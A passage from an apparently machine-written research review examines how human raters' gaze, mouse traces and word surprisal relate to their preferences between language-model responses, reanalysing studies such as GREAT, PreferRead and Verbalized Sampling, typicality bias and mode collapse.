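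Another result from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues supports this. They ran the responses through a language model that other researchers had trained to predict eye movements in ordinary reading. The model processed each response separately, without the labels. It also predicted longer reading times for the rejected responses (d = 0.12), although the difference wasn't significant in the smaller set of 107 pairs that three participants had each read. So at least some of the slowdown seems to come from the wording and would occur even if nobody were judging the text. Less predictable words could explain it, but so could clumsy sentences or rare vocabulary.

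The three studies measured different things, so their results don't really contradict each other. People can return to a response they like, read more of it and spend longer on it while still reading each word quickly. The display also matters, since Lopez-Cardona and colleagues showed the responses one after the other, which left less room for going back to compare them. But the results show that time alone is ambiguous, because a rater may linger on a passage that is hard to follow or one that is useful.

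### The mayonnaise remark

One rater's reading of a pair of responses about beef patties, in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, illustrates the ambiguity. One response says that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in the patties, then adds that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is that "it's used as a weapon" and promises other interesting uses. The other asks whether the user wants something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The rater's attention focused on the weapon remark, which few readers could have predicted, but the rater still chose the response that contained it.

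The recording doesn't show why. The rater may have found the remark funny, or may have disliked it and chosen the response anyway, perhaps because it was longer or offered more recipes. One example, which the researchers picked as an illustration, can't show that odd phrases generally attract attention, but it does show that a long pause doesn't necessarily signal disapproval.

In another of their examples, the prompt is a conversation about how many egg yolks to eat. The rater spent more time on the user's short questions than on the assistant's wordy earlier reply. Raters need to know what the user wanted before they can judge the answers, so the rater seems to have been reading for a purpose. This fits Gruteke Klein and colleagues' finding that surprisal explains less of people's reading times when they have a question in mind.

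If a few surprising words decided most preferences, raters who chose the same text should often have dwelt on the same words. The PreferRead data allow a rough test. For every two raters who compared the same two texts, the researchers divided the number of words both had dwelt on by the number at least one had. This ratio averaged 0.16 for raters who agreed and 0.13 for those who disagreed. The difference (p = 0.021) isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

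Both figures are low. Two people who each focused on a random quarter of the words would score about 0.14, so there is little sign that raters find the same words important. But the test is too coarse to rule out a decisive phrase. Under the same assumption, if agreeing raters shared one more phrase of about five words, their overlap would rise by about 0.03, which is the difference the researchers found. A test limited to high-surprisal spans would be much more sensitive to such a phrase than one that counts every word.

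### Predicting the choice

Chang and colleagues tested whether recordings of a person's mouse and eye movements help predict which response they will prefer. Predicting this from the text alone is difficult because today's popular models seldom make errors that are obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic. The text-only predictors were right only about 55% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of several predictors on 695 side-by-side comparisons. ModernBERT is a small language model, and a random forest is a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

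| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, text only | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT, text and traces | 59.0% |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest, selected features, gaze but no mouse | 60.9% |
| Random forest, selected features, mouse but no gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest, selected features, mouse and gaze | 64.2% |

The researchers' main result, the rise from 55% to 64%, compares two different kinds of predictor. Adding the traces to ModernBERT gained only 3.5 points. The 64% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the predictor on. Without that selection, the random forest reached 61%. The traces do seem to contain information about the choice, and the room for improvement may be limited, since people who judged the same responses again in the small study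 for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept their preference only 68% of the time.

The features describe how long someone spent on each response, how far into it they got and where in it they were at different times, but not which words they looked at. The further people read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off. This could be because people are more inclined to finish an answer they like. The recordings also include periods when participants were marking their preference or typing the next question, and someone writing a follow-up question may well look back at the better answer. The researchers estimated when these periods were and computed many of the features both with and without them, but the random forest could use both versions.

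They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models with DPO. Predictions from the mouse traces without the gaze data improved the models' responses most, by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale as scored by GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.11 for the participants' own labels. The researchers attribute the difference partly to their training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the participants' labels. The traces might therefore help to identify which labels are reliable. Each preference used in training still compared two whole responses, so the results don't show which passages mattered.

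### Adding surprisal to the recordings

Among studies with similar recordings, only *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed surprisal as well as collecting gaze and ratings. Someone would have to add surprisal to the three datasets here. Of these, PreferRead is the most promising, with about 3,000 trials and an average of 272 words in each pair of responses, or roughly 800,000 single-word observations.

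The first step would be to compute each word's surprisal under two base models of different sizes, with the prompt in the context but not the other response. A result from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also favours including the prompt. They compared people's reading times with attention weights, which measure how strongly the tokens of a text draw on one another, in three reward models. The two matched more closely when the models had the prompt as well as the response. This support is only indirect because attention weights don't measure surprisal.

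The next step would be to estimate how much longer the cursor stays on a word for each additional bit of surprisal, controlling for the word's length and frequency, the side of the screen and the individual rater. The most important control is the word's position in the response. Opening words tend to be hard to predict because they have the least context before them, and raters pay more attention to the opening anyway. Without this control, raters could seem to be drawn to surprising words when they were just starting at the beginning.

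Skipped words need separate treatment. The PreferRead researchers discarded any stay of less than 160 ms, so a word that the rater passed over quickly counts as having received no attention. Predictable words will often fall into this group. An analysis should therefore test first whether surprisal affects the chance that a rater stops on a word, and then whether it affects how long the rater stops. It should also separate first readings from later ones, since Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that surprisal has a weaker effect during rereading.

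A fair benchmark for raters would be people who read the same responses by mouse without judging them. If raters slowed down more per bit than those readers, judging itself would be directing their attention to unpredictable words. The 2 to 4 ms per bit that Wilcox and colleagues found in ordinary reading is a less fair benchmark, because Oğuz and colleagues found larger effects with the mouse than an earlier study had found with an eye-tracker and similar sentences.

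The other two datasets could support narrower tests. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' eye-tracker sampled only every 17 ms, so an effect of a few milliseconds per bit would show up only in averages over many words. Any analysis of preference should also use the participants' own choices instead of the original labels. The gaze estimates in IFLLM are probably too imprecise for single words but may be good enough for whole sentences. Chang and colleagues also had participants copy out a sentence after each task, to check whether people look at the sentences they consider significant, but have not yet analysed these answers. Comparing the copied sentence's surprisal with that of other sentences of the same length in the same response would be a simple test of whether people find unpredictable sentences significant.

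These tests all concern attention, but PreferRead could also provide some evidence on whether choices depend on unpredictable spans, because three people judged each pair and didn't all read the same parts. One could compare the choices of raters who uncovered a high-surprisal span with those of raters who skipped it. Both groups judged the same two responses, so differences in quality or length between the responses couldn't explain why their choices differed. The blurring helps because wording that a rater never uncovered can't have influenced them. If skipping high-surprisal spans affected choices no more than skipping low-surprisal spans of the same length, that would count against the idea that preferences depend especially on unpredictable passages.

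Raters choose what to skip, which weakens this comparison. Someone who has already made up their mind will leave more of the losing response unread, and the unread spans will seem to have affected the choice. Researchers could avoid this by using the same website to keep one span blurred throughout, randomly assigning each rater either a high-surprisal or a low-surprisal span of equal length. Raters would notice the gap in either case, so any difference between the two groups' choices would have to come from the content of the missing words.

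## A study that measured surprisal, gaze and preference together

To build the GREAT dataset (Gaze Responses for Evaluating AI Texts), He and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read pairs of model responses and asked which response they preferred. They also computed the surprisal of every word with LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta. No other dataset comes as close to a direct test of whether unpredictable wording affects preference. The researchers report that responses with higher surprisal got better ratings and that gaze data improve predictions of those ratings. Both results are weaker than they look, mainly because the study used only 39 texts.

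### The experiment

The texts came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Six models, ranging from the base model LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered every question, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. For GREAT, the researchers picked responses in plain English, without mathematics or code, that fitted on one screen. The chosen responses averaged 65 words.

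The readers were 38 non-native English speakers on degree courses taught in English. Each read 15 pairs of responses at their own pace, one response at a time. Both responses then appeared together, and the student had 30 seconds to mark a preference on a five-point scale. The gaze data come from the reading stage, so they don't include the final check of the chosen response, which may have inflated attention to it in PreferRead. After the researchers removed noisy recordings and late ratings, 487 pairs of readings remained.

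Each response has two scores. The MT-Bench score is 2 if the response won its original comparison, 1 if it lost and 1.5 if it tied. The students' score uses the same scale, with 1.25 and 1.75 for weak preferences. He and colleagues call the students' score their main outcome, but their regressions predict the MT-Bench score. The regressions therefore relate the students' eye movements to other people's preferences.

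That substitution may do limited harm, because the two scores matched 80% of the time after the researchers merged weak and strong preferences. Agreement was below 60% in the other recordings of raters' gaze. MT-Bench probably produces easier comparisons because its models differ so much in ability. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's about 70% of the time for evenly matched models and nearly always for the most unequal ones. But when one response is plainly better, a few surprising words are unlikely to change which one people prefer.

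### Surprisal and fixation time

The correlation between a word's surprisal and how long readers looked at it was 0.072. This is statistically significant because the sample includes tens of thousands of word readings, but surprisal accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in looking time.

A correlation this small is roughly what surprisal theory would predict. Suppose each bit of surprisal adds 3.75 ms to the time spent on a word, surprisal has a standard deviation of 4 bits across words, and that time has a standard deviation of 200 ms (the last two figures are guesses). The expected correlation is then 3.75 × 4 / 200, or 0.075. The result doesn't suggest that these readers ignored unpredictable words, or that wanting to judge the text made them pay special attention to such words. The correlation doesn't control for word length or frequency, which may account for some of it.

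### The sum and the average

In the main regression, responses with higher NLL had higher MT-Bench scores, with an R-squared of 0.06. He and colleagues add up the surprisal of a response's tokens instead of averaging it, so their NLL also reflects length, and the result doesn't by itself show that people prefer less predictable text.

An invented pair of responses shows how much this matters. The last row uses a compromise between the sum and the average, which *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) calls PenLP. It divides the sum by ((5 + number of tokens) / 6)^0.8, which corrects for length less strongly than averaging does.

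| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 80 |
| Average surprisal (bits per token) | 3 | 2 |
| Total surprisal (bits) | 120 | 160 |
| Total with the PenLP correction | 23.9 | 19.2 |

If raters choose the long response, they appear to prefer surprising text when judged by the total, but predictable text when judged by the other two measures.

Length could easily have a large enough effect to explain the result. The coefficient for NLL is 0.027, and the probability curves in the paper imply that this is the change in log-odds per unit of NLL. Responses had an average NLL of 150 for GPT-4 and 220 for Claude-v1, which suggests roughly 2.5 units per word. Ten more words of ordinary text would then add 25 units and nearly double the odds of winning. In MT-Bench as a whole, Fadnis, Patel and colleagues (2024) found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its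 win rate, whether the judges were humans or GPT-4 (*InspectorRAGet*).

Researchers who use sentence probabilities to predict other human judgments have faced the same problem. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), average log-probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences somewhat better than measures that didn't correct for length. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) put total log-probability, the average and the PenLP measure into one regression to predict which of two sentences people would choose. A similar regression would have been easy to run for GREAT.

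He and colleagues write in an appendix to the GREAT paper that models with lower NLL, such as GPT-4, generally received higher ratings. This seems to contradict the regression and makes the direction of the effect harder to interpret, though both findings could be true. The regression gives each model its own intercept, so it mostly compares responses by the same model, and a model's longer responses might win more often even if the best models write predictable text. But the comparison between models also uses total NLL, so GPT-4's low NLL may only mean that its selected responses were short.

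### How many texts, how many observations

The reported p-value for NLL is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The calculation treats each reading of a response as a separate observation, which gives about 970 observations in total. But a response has the same NLL and MT-Bench score whoever reads it, so if 25 students read one response, the regression counts the same pair of numbers 25 times.

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) describes this extreme case for medical surveys. If all the patients in a practice are identical, measuring more than one of them adds no information, so the effective sample size is the number of practices. For GREAT, it is the number of texts. An R-squared of 0.06 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, which has a p-value of about 0.13 with 39 independent texts. The GREAT paper also gives an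 average of 16.6 readers per text, which would imply about 59 texts instead of 39 and a p-value of about 0.06. Both p-values are probably too low, because the scores come in pairs and one response's win is another's loss.

A change this large in the p-value is not unusual with repeated measurements. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with two rats, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, but the correct analysis gives 0.287.

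The regressions allow for differences between the models that wrote the responses, and those with gaze measures also allow for differences between readers, but none allows for differences between texts. Psycholinguists have warned for decades that without this, a result that holds for particular words or texts may not hold for others. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* gives the example of a brain area that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", which may or may not respond more to nouns than to verbs in general. Similarly, GREAT can show that the more surprising of these 39 responses tended to win, but it provides little evidence about responses in general.

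### What the gaze measures add

He and colleagues used three gaze measures. The first is reading time per pixel, which is high when someone reads slowly. The others are the number of backward eye movements and the total time the eyes rested on the text (fixation time). The table compares the predicted and observed relations with the MT-Bench score.

| Predictor | Predicted relation | Observed relation | R-squared |
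|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | – | Positive | 0.062 |
| Time per pixel | Negative | Positive | 0.064 |
| Backward eye movements | Positive | Positive | 0.033 |
| Total fixation time | Negative | Negative | 0.013 |
| All three gaze measures | – | – | 0.099 |
| Gaze measures and NLL | – | – | 0.119 |

The researchers predicted that people would read better responses faster, because good writing is fluent. They found the opposite but reported it as support for the hypothesis, arguing that slower reading shows greater engagement. That may be reasonable, but it is a different hypothesis, and slow reading can equally be a sign of difficulty.

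The gaze results also complicate the explanation based on length. Readers spent less total time fixating on the winning responses, which suggests those responses were not longer, since longer texts take longer to read. But the winning responses also drew more backward eye movements, as longer texts should. With so few texts, either pattern could be due to chance. Anyone with the data could count the words to check whether the winning responses were longer.

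Adding gaze to NLL nearly doubles R-squared, from 0.062 to 0.119. But BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, improves only from 1017 to 1016. The p-values for the gaze measures have the same weakness as the one for NLL, because the score being predicted is the same for every reader of a given text.

### Tests on held-out data

He and colleagues also tested their regressions on held-out data. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.308 with NLL alone, 0.229 with gaze alone and 0.337 with both. Adding gaze to NLL therefore raised the correlation by 0.029, and the paper gives no margin of error for that gain.

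The appendix on this test describes an 80/20 split and five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each text out of either the training or the test data. If the researchers split the readings at random, practically every test response also appeared in the training data, with the same NLL and the same MT-Bench score. The test would then show whether the regression works for new readings of texts already in the training data. Other researchers who make predictions from eye movements are more careful. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports separate results for new readers, new texts and both at once, as does the benchmark *EyeBench*. A claim about surprisal and preference depends on the result for new texts.

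The reward model is closer to the question in one respect, because it predicts the students' own preferences. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a small network on LLaMA's internal representation of each response, compressed to 256 numbers, and the response's NLL. On pairs where students had a strong preference, the model picked the one they preferred 60.1% of the time. Adding time per pixel and fixation time as inputs raised this to 63.9%.

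Strong preferences made up about 30% of the data, or about 146 pairs, so the gain is five or six pairs. The researchers tried four combinations of gaze measures, and the lowest of the four p-values was 0.039, which would not be significant after correcting for four tests. When they trained and tested on all the pairs, including ties and weak preferences, the best combination raised accuracy from 50.5% to 51.7%. None of these comparisons shows how much surprisal contributes, because every version of the network had surprisal (NLL) as an input.

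### A more informative analysis

Apart from the correlation with fixation time, all these results concern whole responses. Suppose two 60-word responses each have 180 bits of surprisal. In one, every word has 3 bits. In the other, a five-word phrase has 12 bits per word and the remaining words have about 2.2 each. The two responses have the same surprisal in the regressions, so a preference for responses with high NLL could come from one striking phrase or from slightly less predictable wording throughout.

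The public release of *GREAT* includes the NLL of every word and a record of which word each fixation fell on, so researchers could separate these possibilities without collecting new data. For each response, they could compute the average surprisal per word and the peak, meaning the highest average over any five consecutive words. A single word would be a poor choice for the peak because it would often be an unfamiliar name. They could then fit a model to the students' preferences:

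preference for A over B = b₁ × (difference in average surprisal) + b₂ × (difference in peak surprisal) + b₃ × (difference in word count) + pair effect + reader effect

If unpredictable passages matter more than the rest of the text, b₂ should differ from zero with the other two differences held fixed. The model must include word count because a longer response has more five-word stretches and so tends to have a higher peak. The pair effect is a random effect, which treats the pairs as a sample from all the pairs the study might have used. If some responses appear in several pairs, each response must also have a random effect. The model has to use the students' own preferences because the MT-Bench score is the same for every reader of a pair.

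Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, made a similar comparison for single sentences. They tested how well several summaries of a sentence's surprisal predicted reading times and judgments of acceptability (whether the sentence sounds natural). The highest surprisal of any one word was a much weaker predictor than the total. In one set of acceptability judgments, the total improved the fit to new data by 13.9 units and the maximum by 5.0. The results for reading times were similar, even with word count controlled. The best predictor of acceptability judgments was a sum that gave somewhat more weight to high-surprisal words. Those words therefore seem to count for more than their share of the total, but the judgment doesn't depend on the most surprising word alone. Preferences between whole responses may work differently, since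 raters also care about whether an answer is true and useful.

The reanalysis could show whether the reported effect of NLL remains after controlling for length, but 39 texts are too few to detect a small effect. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.44 or larger. Detecting a correlation of 0.25, the size that GREAT found, would take around 120 independent texts. Relating preference to surprisal doesn't require an eye-tracker, so the researchers could apply the same model to larger datasets. MT-Bench alone has 1,200 pairings of models' answers to its questions and about 3,000 human votes.

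## Do raters favour predictable or unpredictable responses overall?

In GREAT, responses with higher total surprisal tended to win, but that result came from 39 texts and may only reflect the length of the responses. Larger studies have compared the probability of whole texts with people's ratings, and the two best-known findings seem to contradict each other. Research on text generation found that people dislike text to which a language model assigns too high a probability. An analysis of preference data found that raters tend to favour the more probable of two equally correct responses.

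### The probability-quality paradox

The text that a language model assigns the highest probability often isn't good, even though the model learns from text that people wrote. In 2020 Holtzman and colleagues reported that searching for the most probable continuation of a story produces dull, generic prose. In machine translation, the most probable output is often no text at all. Drawing tokens at random from the model's probabilities gives text that is much less probable and often better. Hugh Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues found in 2021 that ratings rise with probability up to a point and then fall.

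Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, suggest an explanation based on what people expect. People expect a text to carry about as much surprisal as an average text of its kind, on this account, and find it unnatural if it carries much more or much less. The paper uses the analogy of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which has a surprisal of 74 bits. But nobody would expect that sequence. A typical one has about 60 heads and a surprisal of about 97 bits.

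To test this, they had GPT-2 write stories from prompts and another model, BART, summarise news articles. They used several methods of choosing tokens, from always taking the most probable one to plain random sampling. Five raters scored 200 texts per method and task on a scale from 0 to 7. They judged the stories on fluency and naturalness. The researchers also drew 100 random samples for each prompt and averaged their surprisal to estimate the entropy, which is the expected surprisal of a text for that prompt.

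Texts within one standard deviation of the expected surprisal had higher average scores than texts outside that range (p < 0.001). Human-written stories clustered around the expected value and ranked first or tied for first in 63% of cases. The lowest-ranked stories had far less surprisal. The pattern was the same for average surprisal per token, so length can't fully explain it.

Meister and colleagues' experiment shows that people dislike text that is too predictable, but it barely tests whether they also dislike text that is too unpredictable. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had surprisal above the range, because nearly all the generation methods favour probable tokens, and Meister and colleagues acknowledge that they have no representative sample of such texts. The predictable text also came from older models using methods known for dull output, and few current chat responses resemble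 it.

### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at preference data instead. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and tend to believe what is easy to process. The researchers therefore expected raters to favour conventional text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measured how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model.

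Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters gave each response separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They computed each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A is the more helpful = α × (average log-probability of A − average log-probability of B)

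A positive α means that raters favour the more probable response. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama (95% interval about 0.43 to 0.71) and 0.65 with GLM (about 0.51 to 0.79). When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness, and controlled for correctness, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

Surprisal is measured here in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The reported odds ratios imply that the responses in a matched pair typically differed by about 0.6 nats per token. A response that is more probable than its rival by that amount has about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, rather than 50%. The paper's gain of 17 to 19 percentage points is the difference between being one standard deviation less probable than the rival and one standard deviation more probable.

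That is a clear effect, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A response with a garbled sentence or broken formatting is less probable and less helpful, even if its facts are right. A correct response can also leave half of the question unanswered. The estimate of α includes the effect of every such quality that correlates with probability, as well as any effect of length. Typicality bias in the strict sense, a preference for probable text at equal quality, could be much smaller than 0.57. HelpSteer's raters also scored each response individually, so the "choice" between the two responses in a pair is reconstructed from their scores.

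Zhang and colleagues then ran a simpler check on four other datasets. For 2,500 pairs from each, they counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability. The table shows the range across five base models.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred response was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
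| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no bias. Only two of the datasets consist of human judgments, and one of them shows the weakest effect. This check also doesn't control for correctness. A good model often gives true answers, such as "Canberra", a higher probability than false ones, so a rater who cared only about truth would still tend to pick the more probable response.

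### From a mild bias to a narrow model

*Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is mainly about mode collapse. This is the tendency of preference-trained models to give nearly the same answer every time, such as one joke about coffee out of the many they could tell. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small typicality bias is enough to cause it. Suppose the reward for a response y is its true quality q plus a bonus for typicality:

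r(y) = q(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of the whole response under the reference model. With β as the weight of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the reference model, the known solution for the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Substituting the reward into the solution produces the factor exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)), which is simply π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

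π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y) / β)

Without typicality bias, the exponent is 1, and two equally good responses keep the relative probabilities they had before training. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If the reference model is twice as likely to produce one joke as another equally good one, the trained model is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce it, and the first joke's share of the pair rises from 67% to 98%.

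The bias matters most when two responses are nearly equal in quality, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it a tiebreaker. For raters to choose the two jokes equally often, the second joke's true quality would have to be higher by β × ln 64, or 0.42 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, unbiased raters would prefer a joke with that advantage 60% of the time.

This derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the measured α of 0.57 applies to the average per token. For responses that are all N tokens long, the average is the total divided by N, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(Nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, that is 1.29 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. The 2:1 ratio becomes 2.4:1 for the joke and hardly changes for the answer, so the measured bias doesn't support sharpening as strong as in the 64:1 example. The bias could still matter in practice,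 because two long responses rarely have total probabilities as close as 2:1. If the log-probability of one is higher by 0.6 nats per token, the bonus multiplies its odds by about 30 at any length.

Mode collapse is weak evidence that raters have this bias, because it has other possible causes. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), RLHF exaggerates majority preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one of two equally probable synonyms and β is 0.1, the trained model in the solution above chooses that synonym about 58 times as often as the other, even without a typicality bonus. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising average reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding about raters but points out that collapse is not inevitable,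 since some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match.

To remedy the collapse, Zhang and colleagues also suggest asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But the prompt might help regardless of what caused the collapse, so its success is weak evidence about what raters prefer.

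### How a few tokens can dominate the score

In the answer about Australia's capital, "Sydney" accounted for most of the total surprisal. One token can also dominate the log-probability of a much longer response. For example, if a response has 100 tokens with a probability of about 0.9 each (0.1 nats) and one token with a probability of 6 in a million (12 nats), the 100 predictable tokens add up to only 10 nats, less than the single improbable one.

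Surprisal can't fall below zero, so a token at 0.1 nats can become more predictable by at most 0.1 nats. Replacing the 12-nat token with one at 2 nats lowers the total by 10 nats, as much as making all the others perfectly predictable. So if a reward includes a bonus for log-probability, the easiest way to raise that bonus is to remove improbable words. A bias towards probable text may therefore act mainly as a penalty on a few high-surprisal spans. The penalty depends only on how improbable a span is, whether it contains a typo, a false claim, a fresh image or somebody's surname.

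This is arithmetic about the score and doesn't show what raters noticed. A rater who found a response slightly stilted throughout and a rater who disliked one bizarre phrase could both produce a positive α. In a 101-token response, a typical difference of 0.6 nats per token adds up to about 61 nats. Six tokens, each with surprisal 10 nats higher, would account for nearly all of that total, and so would a small increase in the surprisal of every token.

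The estimated weight also limits how much one token can matter. Replacing the 12-nat token lowers the average surprisal by 0.1 nats, which at α = 0.57 raises the response's chance of winning from 50% to 51.4%. If the invented α of 0.5 applied to total surprisal instead, the same replacement would raise it to 99%. Raters don't behave like that, or almost any response with an unfamiliar surname would lose. At the estimated weight, one improbable word hardly matters unless raters react to it more strongly than to the same amount of surprisal spread over the text. Testing this requires separating the two effects. The model proposed for GREAT would do so by using average and peak surprisal as separate predictors, and it would also work on HelpSteer, which has thousands of pairs.

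### Whether the two findings conflict

Perhaps the two studies covered different ranges of probability. Most of the badly rated stories in Meister and colleagues' experiment were far too predictable, and few of HelpSteer's assistant responses are likely to be that predictable. If most of HelpSteer's responses have more surprisal than a typical text for their prompt, raters should favour the more probable ones, and both findings would fit a single curve in which ratings peak at intermediate surprisal.

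One reason to doubt this is that model output is usually more predictable than human writing. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, had language models continue published short stories one sentence at a time. The original sentences typically had two to four times as much surprisal as the models' versions. Part of that gap arises because each model scored its own text, which is easy for it to predict. Still, the gap suggests that assistant responses may lie on the predictable side of the peak. If so, Meister and colleagues' account implies that raters should favour the less probable response.

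Researchers could settle this with existing data by sampling 100 responses to each HelpSteer prompt from a base model, estimating the expected surprisal per token, and checking where each rated response falls. If the ranges explain the disagreement, raters should favour the more probable response when both have higher surprisal than expected, and the less probable one when both have lower surprisal than expected. If raters favour the more probable response in both cases, the peak doesn't apply to assistant responses.

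Ratings of helpfulness could keep rising with probability past the point where ratings of naturalness start to fall, because the raters were answering different questions. A story can be natural in countless ways, and a completely predictable one is boring, but someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants the expected answer.

The relation between probability and quality can also change with the way researchers obtained the texts, even if raters' tastes stay the same. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, proved that in large batches of text from a preference-trained model, a higher average reward comes with a lower average log-probability under the original model. Under the best policy, the trained model's log-probability equals the original model's log-probability plus the reward divided by a constant β, minus another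 constant. The trained model's average log-probability is nearly fixed in a large batch, so if one of the two averages rises, the other must fall. This holds even if the reward includes a typicality bonus. The result concerns batches and reward-model scores, so it doesn't determine which of two responses a person will prefer.

The peak also limits the typicality argument. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the bonus keeps growing as text becomes more probable, so there is no peak. Taken to the extreme, the bonus leads to the single most probable response, which is the kind of text people disliked in the earlier experiments. The formula's quality term should stop the model before that point, but only if the reward model has learned that such text is bad.

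### Newer tests with stories and scientific papers

Three more recent studies relate surprisal to ratings of writing, and the direction of the relationship differs between them. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people to rate 200 short stories on creativity and ten related qualities. Internet users wrote half of the stories, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. The researchers used a base version of Llama 3 to measure each story's perplexity, the exponential of its average surprisal in nats. People rated less predictable stories slightly lower on almost every quality. The strongest correlations were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

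This agrees with typicality bias, but it is hard to interpret because the correlation combines human and model stories. The models' stories were probably more predictable, and people rated them higher for elaboration (3.54 against 3.17 out of 5). Perplexity and elaboration would then be correlated even if predictability made no difference among stories from the same source. Calculating the correlation separately for human and model stories would show whether predictability matters within each group.

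Sui found the opposite. Sentences with higher surprisal tended to have slightly higher quality, with average correlations of 0.07 for the authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models'. In about a third of the tests, quality rose with surprisal and then fell, as Meister and colleagues would predict. But they would expect the peak to be near the mean, and for the authors' sentences it was about two standard deviations above it. The curve also explained less than 1% more of the variation than a straight line.

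However, the quality scores for these sentences came from a reward model, not from people. The model was trained on experts' preferences between pieces of creative writing, and experts may value originality more than ordinary raters do. It scored each sentence together with the story before it, in passages of 150 to 400 words, so surprisal wasn't measured for most of the text it scored. That could be one reason the correlations are so small.

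Peer reviewers resemble both groups, since they are experts but judge whether a text is sound and useful. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) compared the perplexity of 8,005 conference papers with their reviewers' ratings. Average ratings rose with perplexity, but the correlation was only about 0.03, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. The effect was clearer among the top papers, as less predictable papers were more likely to receive extremely positive ratings and award-winning papers had higher perplexity than others. This may be because reviewers are supposed to reward new ideas, which are hard to predict.

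These results show no general preference for predictable or unpredictable text. The best evidence on ordinary raters of assistant responses comes from HelpSteer, where raters tended to prefer predictable text. When the task rewards novelty and the judges are experts, or a model trained on experts' choices, the correlation is weaker and tends to favour unpredictable text. All the correlations are small, so average surprisal over a whole text is a poor guide to which text someone will prefer.

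### Human raters and model judges

Developers often use a language model in place of human raters. For example, GPT-4 labelled the pairs in UltraFeedback. If models favour predictable text more than people do, such data will overstate how strong typicality bias is in humans.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model judges with people on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. It first examined models' tendency to favour their own output. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

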